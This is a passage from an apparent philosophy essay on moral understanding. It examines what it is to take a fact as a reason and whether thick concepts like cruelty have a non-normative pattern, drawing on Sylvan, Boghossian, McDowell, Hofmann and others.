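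A more promising suggestion is that Anna understands why lying to her family would be wrong *in one respect*. She can be right about this even though she is mistaken about what to do overall. This suggestion seems to describe Anna well, but Dishaw thinks it fails for Pierre, his name for a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's. Pierre wants to join the French resistance during the German occupation. His brother has already died in it, and his grieving mother lives alone. Suppose he ought to stay with her but decides to join.

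In one version of the case, the only moral judgements Pierre makes while deciding are that he would be a bad son if he left and that it would be dishonourable to stay. He is being too hard on himself, and both judgements are false, so he can't understand why either is true. But he is right that his mother's needs and the risks his compatriots are taking both matter to his decision.

In another version, Pierre has no concept of an act being wrong in one respect. It seems to him that he ought to stay when he pictures his mother, and that he ought to join when he pictures his friends risking their lives. He ends up with one moral belief, that he ought to join, and it is false. So he doesn't understand the explanation of any moral truth about his situation, though he still seems to have some moral understanding.

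Dishaw admits that this last version is artificial. A defender of the usual account could reply that if his mother's grief pulls Pierre towards staying, he must at least believe there is something to be said for staying, which is a true belief about one aspect of the choice. This reply assumes that people cannot treat something as a reason without believing that it is one. The first version is harder to answer in this way, because it is ordinary to notice the right things and describe them in the wrong moral terms.

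Nebel's *Normative Reasons as Reasons Why We Ought* (2018) seems to offer the usual account another way to avoid the problem. Nebel argues that there can be reasons why we ought to do something even when it isn't true that we ought to do it. When Abraham Lincoln's government was deciding whether to release two Confederate diplomats, Lincoln told his secretary of state to give the reasons why they ought to be released, while Lincoln himself tried to give the reasons why they ought not to be. He didn't think both conclusions were true. Nebel suggests this makes sense because an option can be better in some respects and worse in others.

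Anna could then understand some of the reasons why she ought to lie, even though she ought not to lie. But Nebel accepts that explanations seem to require that what they explain is true, so these reasons wouldn't explain any fact about what Anna ought to do. On his view, a reason why someone ought to act just is a normative reason for her to act. If Anna understands reasons of this kind, she understands what Dishaw says she understands.

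The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes understanding why something is so from understanding a subject matter, which may be more compatible with having some false beliefs. A historian can understand a war and be wrong about one battle, and Anna may likewise understand her predicament despite her false conclusion. That seems right, but most of what she understands about the predicament is how its features bear on her choice.

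### What normative understanding requires

Dishaw doesn't give a full definition, but he thinks a person understands how a consideration R bears on what to do only if:

1. R is true;
2. the person is aware of R;
3. the person conceives of R as important;
4. the person is disposed to use R correctly in deliberating about what to do.

Suppose you are in bed on a Sunday, wondering whether to go jogging, when the sound of moving trucks reminds you that you promised to help a friend move. You stop thinking about jogging and start thinking about what to wear for carrying furniture and whether you can get there in time. You evidently take the promise to be important. You may never have deliberated whether to keep it, but to grasp it as a reason you only need to be disposed to use it well if you do deliberate.

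Dishaw's conditions don't require you to know why the promise is a reason. It might be a reason because you couldn't rationally will a world in which everyone broke inconvenient promises, or because a rule of keeping promises has the best results. Some reasons, such as Konstantin's for marrying Kitty, may have no explanation. If normative understanding required an explanation of why something is a reason, it would be the usual kind of understanding applied to a different fact.

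The fourth condition, correct use, matters most. Suppose a more cautious hedge fund manager drops his plan because wrongdoing makes bad headlines. He is aware that the price rise would be wrong, thinks this is important, and counts it against the plan. But he would go ahead if he could keep the scheme secret, so he isn't using the wrongness correctly. Dishaw doesn't say in detail what correct use is. It can't require reaching the right conclusion, or Anna would have no normative understanding. Presumably it involves counting each consideration on the right side and giving it roughly the right weight, which people can do more or less well.

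Dishaw accepts that explaining moral facts is also a kind of moral understanding. He calls the practical kind especially central, because being skilled at explaining would not make up for what the manager lacks. His account seems less natural when nothing can be done. Dishaw says that a historian who understands why a law repealed centuries ago was unjust may still have a reason to oppose any law like it. That is true, but having a reason to oppose similar laws is an odd description of what she has understood about the old one.

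Nobody seems to have published a reply to Dishaw yet. *The Shape of Moral Understanding* (2025), a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, agrees that moral understanding takes more than understanding that q is why p, and connects moral understanding with practical reasoning. But it gives a larger role to perception, and to the concepts and language people use to make sense of the world. On that view, Pierre would probably understand less if his only moral concept were that of what he ought to do overall.

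Whether grasping is just more knowledge also remains open. Sliwa could agree that people grasp the reason relation, but say they do so by knowing how strongly a fact counts for or against an act and when it stops counting. Hills could say they do so by being able to use the fact to decide what to do, which is nearly Dishaw's fourth condition.

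## What it is to take a fact as a reason

Dishaw holds that understanding how the stranger's pain bears on what to do involves conceiving of the pain as important. This fits Sara better than Tom, who has only his adviser's word that the pain is important. But conceiving of it as important could be a belief, an impression, a tendency or a skill, and who can take a fact as a reason depends on which of these it is.

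### Aleks's two paths

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities. Her example is Aleks, who has to choose between two paths home. Path A is quick, but he would injure a bystander by taking it. Path B takes longer, but he would injure nobody.

- *Sensitivity*: Aleks picks out the injury as morally relevant.
- *Recognition*: he counts the injury against taking path A.
- *Regulative control*: he adjusts his decision to the reasons he recognises, and would decide differently if they were different.

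Aleks could have the first capacity without the second, as Dishaw's hedge fund manager does. He might notice that path A would injure someone, and know that people call this sort of thing a moral matter, but not count the injury against the path.

Semler also describes the reverse case, a man who knows that causing pain is a reason against an act but reads faces so badly that he often fails to realise someone is in pain. He would respond at once if you told him that the bystander was hurt, whereas telling the manager more about the patients would change nothing.

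Sensitivity in Semler's sense already takes more than detection. Dora knows from her device that the stranger is in pain, but she doesn't pick out the pain *as* morally relevant. The manager's case suggests how seeing an injury as morally relevant could differ from seeing it as a reason. An atheist can learn which foods a religion forbids, and sort a menu accordingly, without thinking that anyone has a reason to avoid them. The manager seems to sort facts into moral and non-moral in the same detached way.

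It is harder to say what recognition adds. Semler says that a person takes up a piece of information as a reason if it features as a reason when she evaluates possible acts. This is surely right, but it uses the phrase "as a reason", which is what needs explaining.

### Four accounts of recognition

Let p be the fact that the stranger is in pain, and let a be helping. Philosophers have explained what it is for someone to take p as a reason to do a in at least four ways:

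- *Judgement*: she believes that p is a reason for her to do a.
- *Appearance*: it appears to her that p counts in favour of doing a, whether or not she believes that it does.
- *Treating*: she is disposed to respond to p in all or most of the ways that would be right if p were a reason to do a.
- *Competence*: she treats p as a reason, or feels drawn to, and this comes from an ability to treat facts of that kind as reasons only when they are reasons.

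All four appear in *What Apparent Reasons Appear To Be* (Sylvan 2015), which asks when a consideration is an "apparent reason" for someone, meaning one it would be rational for them to respond to. If your lemonade contains arsenic and you have no way of knowing, you have a decisive reason not to drink it but no apparent reason not to. Sylvan attributes a version of the judgement account to Scanlon and Niko Kolodny, who explain rationality partly through people's beliefs about their reasons.

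On the judgement account, Dora does not take the pain as a reason, because she does not believe that it is one. Tom does believe this, and presumably so does Sara, who would agree that the pain is a reason if anyone asked her. So Tom and Sara both take the pain as a reason on this account, and someone who accepts it has to find the difference between them elsewhere, perhaps in how much else they know.

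The appearance account distinguishes Sara from Tom. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives a good example of an appearance that isn't a belief. It seems to many people that there must be more whole numbers than even numbers, even long after they have learned that there aren't. Sara has an impression of this kind about the pain, while Tom has only the belief, like a colour-blind man who knows from a friend that the berries on a bush are red. Sylvan describes this account but doesn't adopt it, because he would rather not assume that everyone who responds rationally to reasons can have appearances *about* reasons.

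Sylvan's alternative starts from the fact that we can treat something as an F without thinking that it is one. A dog may treat its owners like vending machines, though it surely doesn't seem to the dog that they *are* vending machines. Treating the stranger's pain as a reason to help would involve much more than helping. Sara would look for the best way to relieve the pain, weigh helping against catching her train, feel some regret if she had to leave, and stop fussing once the pain passed. Tom does a little of this. Sylvan requires "all or most" of these responses so as to exclude people who are only pretending, or who suppose for the sake of argument that p is a reason.

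Someone can use a fact in deliberation without taking it as a reason for what they decide to do. Schmidt, in *Where reasons and reasoning come apart*, describes Peter, who gives his husband ten red roses on every wedding anniversary. One morning he wakes up with a hangover, having forgotten the date, and notices that he intends to go to the florist's. He infers that it must be their anniversary, and so decides to give his husband roses. His intention to go to the florist's is a premise in good reasoning, but it doesn't count in favour of giving anyone roses. A kinder person could use Dora's light in the same way. She would infer from the light that someone needed help, and the pain would be her reason to give it.

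Sylvan thinks that treating a fact as a reason isn't enough either, since someone can do it for bad reasons or by luck. His character Julia is very good at drawing conclusions from evidence, except on one subject where she is biased. There she feels drawn to a conclusion that her evidence happens to support strongly. The attraction comes from her bias, not her ability, so her evidence isn't an apparent reason for her. Another character, Weirdo, treats the fact that Bob is six feet tall and Mary five as a reason to believe that Bob is taller. But when he learns that Sally is five feet tall and Billy four, he treats this as a reason to *deny* that Sally is taller.

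Weirdo gets the first case right without grasping why the heights matter. Sylvan doesn't want to require a belief about why they matter, so he requires that where a reason fits a general pattern, the person's ability extends to that pattern. This is close to Hills's requirement that someone who understands an explanation can apply it to a similar case, and it gives the same verdict on Tom, who passes the frightened boy by. Sara presumably has the wider ability. She could still make mistakes, just as a skilful archer can miss when the wind gusts. In Bernard Williams's example, a man orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol and tonic that looks identical. He may be sensible to treat the look of the glass as a reason to drink from it.

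The competence account has other defenders. Hofmann (2024), in *Rationality and Reflection*, describes responding to a reason as exercising know-how, understood as a cluster of dispositions, and refers to detailed theories by Susanne Mantel and by Errol Lord and Sylvan. Sylvan's version differs in requiring only that the person be attracted to treating p as a reason. This matters for morality because a weak-willed person who walks away from the stranger can still count as seeing a reason to stay. But Sylvan explains being attracted as feeling a pull. If that means a conscious feeling, an experienced nurse who helps calmly and feels little would count as seeing less of a reason than a guilty passer-by who keeps walking. It would be better to say that the nurse treats the pain as a reason and that the passer-by is only inclined to.

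### Children, habits and orders

A two-year-old sees her brother crying and brings him her teddy bear. She seems to take his distress as a reason to comfort him, but it is doubtful that she has the concept of a reason. Derek Parfit, whom Sylvan quotes, thought that young children respond rationally to some reasons before they have this concept, and that some adults may never acquire it. If the judgement account is right, either the girl already has the concept or she does not take her brother's distress as a reason.

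One could say that having the concept of a reason consists only in treating facts in the right ways, but that would save the judgement account by turning it into the treating account. One could also suggest that small children have a simpler notion of one thing's favouring another. Sylvan objects that reasons favour beliefs and desires as well as acts, so a child would also need to be able to think about her own beliefs and desires. This is a good point about reasons for belief, but it has less force for moral reasons to act. A girl who gives away her teddy bear can think about giving it away, and that is all she would need for her brother's crying to appear to her to favour doing so. The appearance account may therefore do better with moral reasons than with reasons in general.

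Sylvan argues that a theory of rationality shouldn't depend on contested claims about what concepts are if another theory works without them. He doesn't claim that the case of children refutes either account. His argument seems a sensible way to choose between theories, though it doesn't show what is going on in the girl's mind. She does well by the treating account's standard, at least in a small range of cases. It is less clear whether she has a competence, because she might also bring the bear to someone who was crying with laughter.

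Habits raise a different problem. A father has shut the front door quietly every night for a year because his baby is asleep upstairs. He now does it while thinking about other things, and no belief or impression about reasons occurs to him. Defenders of the judgement account can reply that he still has the belief, just as he still believes Paris is in France when he isn't thinking about it. The treating account explains more directly what makes the baby's sleep his reason. If he knew the baby was at her grandmother's, he would let the door close normally. If he would keep shutting it quietly even years after she had left home, doing so would be a mere habit.

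The version of Tom who cares only about following good advice treats the pain as a reason because his adviser told him to. On the judgement account, he takes the pain as a reason, since he sincerely believes that it is one. On the appearance account, he doesn't, unless his adviser's words have changed how the pain strikes him. The treating account gives a less definite answer. Tom will help, and may cancel an appointment to do it. But he won't look out for other people in pain unless his adviser recommends it, and if the pain stops by itself, he will be pleased only that he has nothing left to do.

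The competence account explains the most about his case. If his adviser had told him that the stranger's red hat was a reason to help, he would have helped people in red hats. He is exercising an ability to follow instructions, which produces good results because his adviser is good. Choosing a reliable adviser is also a competence in responding to reasons, but mainly to reasons for trusting people, and it would serve him equally well if he needed advice about tax.

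### Whether every inference involves a taking

Philosophers of reasoning have had much the same argument about belief. Boghossian describes a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", immediately thinks "there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. Boghossian thinks he lacks a view about how the thoughts are connected. According to Boghossian's Taking Condition, a person who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it and draw the conclusion because of that.

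The condition explains why a mathematician should be upset to learn that the premises of an argument only make its conclusion probable, while a scientist needn't be. The two take their premises to provide different kinds of support. It also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but no ordinary person could take it to follow without seeing a proof.

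The condition doesn't apply neatly to reasons for action, and Boghossian set practical reasoning aside. Broome (2012) imagines someone who reasons from intending an end to intending the means. Taking the proposition that she will achieve the end to support the proposition that she will take the means is plainly not what makes this reasoning. The stranger's pain raises a related difficulty. It may be evidence that Sara will help, but she takes it to count in favour of helping, not as evidence that she will. So if acting for a reason involves a taking, its content has to be normative, which is the hardest kind of content to attribute to a small child.

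Even for beliefs, the most common objection to the condition, which Boghossian raised himself, is that it requires too much thought. Suppose Luke is playing hide-and-seek with Drew and notices Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise, a conclusion or one belief justifying another.

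McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, add two problems. The first is that if a taking is a belief, it should itself be rational, and it is hard to see what would make it so. A detective who takes the fact that the butler's fingerprints are on a weapon to support the butler's guilt seems to have inferred this from a more general principle about fingerprints, and that inference would require another taking. The second is that it is unclear what a taking does. If it works as an extra premise, it starts the regress in Carroll's dialogue. Treating a taking as an appearance instead of a belief helps with the first problem, since nobody has to justify how things strike them, but not with the second.

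One argument for the Taking Condition is that it would be very odd to infer from your horoscope that you will pass an exam while judging that horoscopes give no support to such predictions. McHugh and Way reply that a weaker condition is enough to explain this. A person who infers must not take the premises to fail to support the conclusion, but needn't have any view on the matter. Small children can easily meet that condition. They also accept that inferring plausibly involves *treating* the premises as support, which they distinguish from *representing* them as support. Wright (2012) likewise recommends dropping the Taking Condition, and argues for this by comparing inference with rational action. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly account for everything we ordinarily think we know by inference.

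Boghossian has resisted the treating account. He argues that if drawing a conclusion were only being disposed to draw it, we couldn't explain the disposition by saying that the person follows a rule of inference, because dispositions don't explain themselves. The parallel objection to the treating account would be that Sara is disposed to help *because* she takes the pain as a reason. The treating account can keep some of this explanation, since a general tendency can explain a particular act. But it can't explain why she has the tendency, and most people would think that this depends partly on how the pain strikes her.

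*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) answers the complaint about children by arguing that takings can be tacit. When people first learn to unlock a phone with a fingerprint, they follow the instructions deliberately. Later they do it with their minds elsewhere, but the instructions evidently still guide them, because they go back to the instructions when the phone doesn't respond. Boghossian conjectures that children acquire the notion that one thing can follow from another by age three or four, around when they learn to distinguish how things look from how they are. They certainly use the word "so", and we tell them not to jump to conclusions.

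This works well for Luke and the father at the door, but less well for the girl with the teddy bear. Phone users learned their instructions explicitly, so it makes sense to say they still know them. The girl never learned a rule about comforting people, so she has none to go back to if her brother pushes the bear away.

Boghossian also holds that our most basic takings, the ones we don't derive from other takings, can come only from a vivid intellectual impression and never from testimony. If the same were true of reasons to act, Tom's adviser could get him to believe that pain is a reason but not to take it as one, at least where that taking is basic. That would support the appearance account. But Boghossian's claim is about logic, where someone can often just see that a conclusion follows, and we would need a separate argument to show that anyone sees moral reasons in the same way.

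### Knowing one's reasons as reasons

In a longer-standing philosophical tradition, responding to a reason requires more than taking a fact as a reason. John McDowell holds that to respond rationally to a reason, a person must be able to recognise it as a reason. On his view, people need only be able to step back and ask whether their reasons support what they are doing; they don't have to do so whenever they act. The father at the door could do this, but the girl with the teddy bear presumably couldn't.

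Hofmann wonders what a capacity contributes when nobody is using it. A bridge is safe partly because it could carry a heavy load, even if it never does. But a football team has to score goals to win, and the ability to score isn't enough. If the father responds to his baby's sleep without reflecting, it isn't obvious why his ability to reflect should make his response rational. Hofmann suggests that the capacity may instead matter for whether we can hold a person responsible. That is plausible, since we blame adults who ignore a stranger's pain in a way we don't blame toddlers.

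His main argument is that people often lack the capacity. Suppose you see a grey cup and so believe there is a grey cup there. Your visual system produced that experience through steps you have no access to. If odd lighting had made a blue cup look grey, you would have formed the same belief in the same way, but it would have been false. So whether your experience gives you a good reason depends on whether those steps went well, and you can't find that out by examining the experience.

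Hofmann considers other ways you might find out. Someone could tell you that your eyes were working properly, but then you couldn't learn that a cup is grey just by looking. You would have to learn that the light is good by looking too, so the same question would arise again. He concludes that McDowell's requirement would deprive us of ordinary perceptual knowledge.

A defender of the requirement might say that your reason is the cup's greyness, not your experience of it. Everyone knows that *if* the cup is grey, that is an excellent reason to believe it is. Hofmann answers that to recognise this fact as your reason, you must already know that the cup is grey. If such knowledge always has to rest on a reason, that reason can't be the cup's greyness.

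Being fooled in the bad case may not show that you lack knowledge in the good case. A sleeper may be unable to tell that he is asleep, but it doesn't follow that people who are wide awake can't tell that they are awake. McDowell could similarly say that when the light is normal, you know you are seeing the cup's colour, even though you would be wrong about this in other conditions.

The argument also has less force against a narrower version of the requirement that applies only to reasons for action. Sara's reason is the stranger's pain, and her response is to help. Helping is different from believing that the stranger is in pain, so the circle doesn't arise. However she comes to know about the pain, she can then also know that it is a reason to help. Anyone who wants adults to be able to recognise their moral reasons as reasons faces harder questions about what this ability contributes when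 it isn't used, and why we should deny that children respond to reasons without it.

Hofmann prefers a view with two layers. In the basic layer, a person is aware of a fact and responds to it through a competence, without needing to know that it is a reason. In the reflective layer, she also knows that it is a reason, which puts her in a position to know that her response is justified. This situation is especially good, but it is not the ordinary one. He adds that Carroll's regress seems to make a skill necessary on any view, and asks why a reflective state should be necessary as well.

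Hofmann allows that people can acquire reflective knowledge about their reasons from testimony. A person can therefore have this knowledge with little of the competence, as Tom does, or have some of the competence without any reflective knowledge, like the girl with the teddy bear.

### Under the description "a reason"

Two questions have been running together. One is whether a person recognises a fact *under the description* "a reason", so that the idea of a reason, or of counting in favour, figures in her own thinking. The other is whether she responds to something that is *in fact* a reason, however she thinks of it. The four accounts answer differently:

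| Account | Must she have the concept of a reason? | Must p really be a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Yes | No, since the belief may be false |
| Appearance | Yes, on most views of what an appearance is | No, since appearances can mislead |
| Treating | No | No |
| Competence | No | Not every time, but the ability must usually get it right in good conditions |

The two questions are easy to confuse because we use the concept of a reason to describe people who may not have it. Metz (2018), in *Reasons and Oughts*, points out that when we say someone took a consideration to call for an act, we need the concept of a normative reason to understand the explanation. It doesn't follow that the person needs the concept. Metz also allows that a consideration can move someone who doesn't recognise it as favouring the act, although Raz and others deny this.

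The treating account can allow that a superstitious man goes wrong when he treats a black cat as a reason to stay at home, even if he treats it in every way that would be right if it were one. The account is therefore less permissive than the second column makes it look. Hofmann, in *The norm of reasoning*, compares treating a stranger as a police officer in earnest with doing so in a game. Someone who does it in earnest is open to correction if the stranger isn't an officer. Treating a fact as a reason in earnest likewise aims at responding to a real reason, so the superstitious man fails by a standard that applies to what he is doing, even if he never thinks about that standard.

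One could drop the requirement of recognition entirely. On a view that Sylvan attributes to Parfit and Mark Schroeder among others, p is an apparent reason for someone when p appears to them to be true and would be a reason if it were true. The person needs no concept of a reason and doesn't have to respond to p in any particular way. Because Dora believes that the stranger is in pain, which is a reason to help, she would have an apparent reason to help even though the pain means nothing to her.

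Sylvan thinks such cases refute the view. Suppose Jones knows that P, and P entails Q in a way that only the greatest logicians could see. P is an excellent reason to believe Q, but it would be absurd to call Jones irrational for not believing Q. Telling him more facts of the same kind as P wouldn't help. Learning that P entails Q could help, but so could becoming a better reasoner. In the second case, P would become an apparent reason for him without his acquiring any belief about what supports what.

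Sylvan says that a sociopath may know that an act is wrong and still have no apparent reason against it, because morality may strike him as etiquette strikes someone who sees no point in it. If the hedge fund manager is like that, the same argument implies that he isn't irrational when he raises the price. This verdict is lenient only about his rationality. His act and his understanding are still open to criticism, since the harm to the patients is a weighty reason against raising the price and he fails to see it.

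## Whether the right features can be picked out without seeing their moral point

Someone could build Dora's pain detector without caring about pain, but a cruelty detector would be harder to build. Suppose a teacher reads a boy's clumsy love poem aloud to his class. The cruelty of this is a reason not to do it, but it isn't obvious which features the device should detect. Perhaps cruel acts have nothing in common except what people see in them once they understand what is bad about cruelty. If so, nobody could first learn to detect cruelty and only later see why it matters.

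Philosophers call *cruel* a thick concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thick concepts, such as *kind*, *tactful* and *selfish*, with thin ones, such as *right* and *bad*. Thick concepts are more specific. Almost anything can be bad, but tact has to do with other people's feelings.

### What a kind person notices

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and compares it to perception. Suppose a friend is in trouble on the night of a party and would welcome some comfort. Several guests may know this, but the kind one sees it as the fact that matters and misses the party to talk to him. She needn't think of this as kind, only as "the thing to do".

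McDowell denies that any set of rules could capture what a kind person knows, even though she might seem to be applying a rule such as "comfort friends in trouble". Upsetting people is sometimes compatible with kindness, for instance when somebody else's rights are at stake. However subtle the rules, she would eventually meet a case in which following them mechanically struck her as wrong.

McDowell thinks people resist this because they assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule that someone could write down. He answers with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds 2 each time until he reaches 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, sincerely believing he is going on as before. Nothing he had said or done earlier ruled this out. So even in arithmetic we depend on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and McDowell sees no reason to be suspicious when we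 depend on it more openly in ethics.

That argument concerns people who already have a moral outlook. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell considers people who don't. R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, as he reads them, thought that someone who calls an act cruel is detecting an ordinary feature of it and also taking an attitude towards that feature. If so, an outsider without the attitude should still be able to detect the feature, and so predict which other acts people will call cruel. McNaughton and Rawling quote McDowell's reply in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*. He argues that however many cruel acts we list in non-moral terms, there may be no way to group just those acts together in such terms. The outsider would then have no basis for predicting whether people will call a new act cruel.

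Most philosophers accept supervenience, the claim that two acts can't differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. McDowell points out that this guarantees only some non-moral difference between any cruel act and any act that isn't cruel. The difference could vary from one pair of acts to the next, so there may be no non-moral pattern that all cruel acts share.

### Trying to list what makes a remark cruel

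Margaret Little, whom Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes, suggests that it might be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to leave a person out of a party through forgetfulness. A spinal tap also hurts, but it isn't cruel. These acts are so varied that it may be easier to begin with remarks alone. As a first attempt, a remark is cruel if and only if:

1. it distresses the hearer;
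2. the speaker expects it to;
3. it concerns something the hearer can't change.

A surgeon who tells a violinist that her hand will never recover meets all three conditions without being cruel. We could exclude this case by adding a fourth condition, that the hearer gains nothing from the remark, since the violinist can now plan another career.

But suppose some girls tell a new pupil, who sings badly, that she has a lovely voice. They hope she will sing at the school concert and everyone will laugh at her. The remark delights her, as they knew it would, and she could improve her voice with lessons. The remark fails the first three conditions but is still cruel.

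We could add a separate clause for false praise that leads other people to laugh at someone. That would wrongly include friends who flatter a man into giving an absurd speech at his own birthday party, knowing he will enjoy the laughter as much as they do. An outsider couldn't use the list if we fixed this by requiring that the laughter humiliate the person or that the speaker have no good reason for the remark, because "good reason" is a normative term and "humiliate" may be one too.

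A list with a hundred clauses might do better. But each time, we knew that the list needed correcting because we could already tell whether the remark was cruel.

### Three versions of the claim

Cruelty has no shape at the non-normative level if no non-normative similarity unites all actual and possible cruel acts and nothing else. Väyrynen adds that the similarity must be intelligible independently, so "being the sort of thing cruel people do" wouldn't count. The claim is about cruel acts, not the meaning of "cruel". Cruel acts could share a feature that isn't part of the word's meaning, just as all water contains hydrogen, though hydrogen may not be part of the meaning of "water".

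The claim has at least three versions, each stronger than the one before:

- *No learnable description*: nobody who missed the point of calling acts cruel could learn a non-normative description that fits all and only the cruel ones.
- *No finite description*: every such description would be infinitely long.
- *No pattern*: cruel acts have no real non-normative similarity, not even one that would take forever to describe.

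A finite description could still be too long for any human to learn, for example if it ran to a billion pages. A pattern could also have no finite description. Frank Jackson, who thinks moral properties are descriptive properties, allows that a full description of right acts might be an infinite list of alternatives. According to McNaughton and Rawling, he thinks we may therefore need moral words in practice to capture what those alternatives have in common.

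It isn't clear which version McDowell means. He says that if someone coined a non-moral word for exactly the things a moral word covers, people might be able to learn it only by first mastering the moral word. That suggests the first version. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, reads him as proposing the third, that there is no non-evaluative feature for the outsider to find. Roberts also notes that McDowell shows only that this is possible. McDowell's point about supervenience removes one reason to expect a pattern, but it gives no reason to think there isn't one.

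### The reply from patterns

Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern. They point out how much our moral judgements depend on non-moral information. You learn that someone broke a promise, and conclude that she acted wrongly. You change your mind when you learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change it back when you discover that many more people died as a result.

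Their main argument, as Tsu explains it in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012), is about learning. We learn a moral word from finitely many examples and can then apply it correctly to new cases. The best explanation, they argue, is that we have picked up on something the old and new cases have in common, perhaps something enormously complex.

Things of one kind need not all share a single simple feature. Wittgenstein thought games are linked only by overlapping similarities. Suppose the first and second games share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four still share the feature of having F1 or F2 or F3.

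They also argue that if right acts had nothing in common besides being right, it would be arbitrary to use one word for them all. We expect people to justify their moral distinctions by pointing to other differences. Someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural, for example, should explain why he doesn't oppose spectacles. But he can do that by naming one relevant difference between the two, without having a pattern that covers every wrong act.

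The argument from learning is harder to answer. McDowell had discussed the problem in 1979: a pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears a little about why, and then copes with new ones. This is remarkable, but McDowell thinks guessing a universal formula from the same few cases would be at least as remarkable. He prefers to say that, because people share a human nature and ways of living, a little teaching can change which similarities they notice. Jay Garfield similarly objects that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, and nobody has produced one.

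If teaching makes pupils notice similarities between cruel remarks, there are presumably similarities to notice. McDowell can say that only someone with a moral outlook could notice them. The argument from learning doesn't refute that, because the people who learn the word "cruel" already know what it is like to be hurt and embarrassed. Their success doesn't suggest that an outsider could learn it too.

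Tsu also defends the no-pattern view with research on how people use concepts. Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds, which suggests that they learn the features of typical birds rather than a feature that all birds share. John Horty thinks that we learn defaults, such as "birds fly", along with what defeats them. Children might likewise learn that mocking someone's looks is usually cruel, and later that it often isn't between old friends.

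These are plausible accounts of learning, but they don't show that there is no pattern. Robins and penguins share an ancestry, however people recognise them. And if a remark were cruel whenever it was similar enough to typical cruel remarks, that similarity would itself be a pattern.

In Tsu's other example, which concerns filial piety, an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A visitor who doesn't know the Chinese tradition could watch several such dances, see what they have in common, and still not know why people call them pious. Tsu uses this to support McDowell, but the visitor has found a pattern without seeing its point. He could recognise the next dance, though probably not a very different act of piety, such as a daughter turning down a job abroad to look after her father.

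### Thick concepts and outsiders

Some philosophers have used the outsider's difficulty to argue that no one can analyse a thick concept into a description and a thin evaluation. Roberts shows that this doesn't follow. Perhaps "tactful" means "good because of certain features that have to do with concern for other people's feelings", without specifying which features. An outsider would then be very unlikely to work out which acts were tactful, because he wouldn't know which features to look for. Working it out would be impossible only if tactful acts had no non-evaluative pattern.

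According to Roberts, anyone who thinks that thick concepts resist all such analysis has to accept the no-pattern version. Tact gives it some support. Leaving a conversation quietly can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to yourself. Even a rude interruption can be tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder. A problem for this version is that two acts could be alike in all their own non-evaluative features and only one of them be tactful, because of something elsewhere in the situation. Roberts says that to rule this out we might have to count the whole world among an act's features.

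Väyrynen doubts that any of this is special to morality. It is also hard to say what all red things or all horses have in common without using the words "red" and "horse". The same goes for "painful", which Väyrynen doesn't regard as an evaluative term. Yet a colour meter can pick out red things, so the difficulty of describing cruelty in other words doesn't show that detecting it requires seeing its moral point.

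Väyrynen also argues that some thick terms have a shape once we fix the context. Suppose that, in a given conversation, being selfish means preferring some amount of happiness for yourself over an amount at least ten units greater for other people. Someone could apply this standard without thinking about selfishness. That seems right, but people rarely announce such a standard. An outsider would have to work out which one was in force, and to do that he may need to see why selfishness matters.

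### What an outsider could track

If cruel remarks have no non-normative pattern at all, nobody can reliably recognise new ones from their non-normative features alone. An outsider could ask an adviser, as Tom does, but would then rely on the adviser's grasp. On this version, tracking cruelty reliably without help requires apprehending it.

This version is hard to reconcile with kind people's success at recognizing cruelty. Only light and sound reach a kind woman's eyes and ears, yet her brain sorts cruel remarks from the rest. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism might explain why people go on applying a concept in the ways we expect. If one does, cruel remarks have at least one thing in common, because they all set off this mechanism in people like her. Jackson would count that as a descriptive similarity.

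McDowell could reply that the mechanism by which people pick out cruel remarks doesn't help us understand why those remarks belong together. McNaughton and Rawling make a similar point about tin openers, which are all physical objects, but grouping them makes no sense in physics because physics has no notion of purpose. The reply may be correct, but a device that copied the mechanism would still pick out the cruel remarks, and language models that judge new cases well may be doing something similar.

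If cruelty merely lacks a finite description, no rulebook could correctly classify every possible remark. A rulebook might still correctly classify nearly everything that people in one town ever say, and fail on oddities like the false praise. Someone using it could then track cruelty across a wide range of ordinary cases without apprehending it.

The most plausible version is that no human outsider could learn the description. This fits our trouble with the list and is compatible with the argument from learning. But it concerns only what people can learn, so something with a much better memory might track cruelty without seeing anything wrong with it.

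Even the strongest version doesn't imply that whoever tracks cruelty will count it *against* an act. The girls who praised the new pupil's voice knew exactly which remark would be cruel and chose it for that reason. McDowell would say that they don't see the situation as a kind person does, because for her the pupil's trust would silence any thought of the fun. But they may be as good as she is at telling which remarks are cruel. McDowell says in a note that people can appreciate a way of thinking from the inside without sharing it, if their own is similar enough. So someone can understand the point of calling something cruel without taking its cruelty as a reason to refrain. This holds on all four accounts of what it is to take something as a reason.

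McNaughton and Rawling argue that the gap would remain even if reasons followed a very simple pattern. Suppose that people have a reason to do something exactly when it would increase happiness. Anne then has a reason to read to Betty, because they would both enjoy it. An outsider who could measure happiness could find every reason anyone had. But he could still miss that their enjoyment is a reason for Anne to read, which is a further fact that holds *because of* the enjoyment.

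## Acting for a reason without recognising it as one

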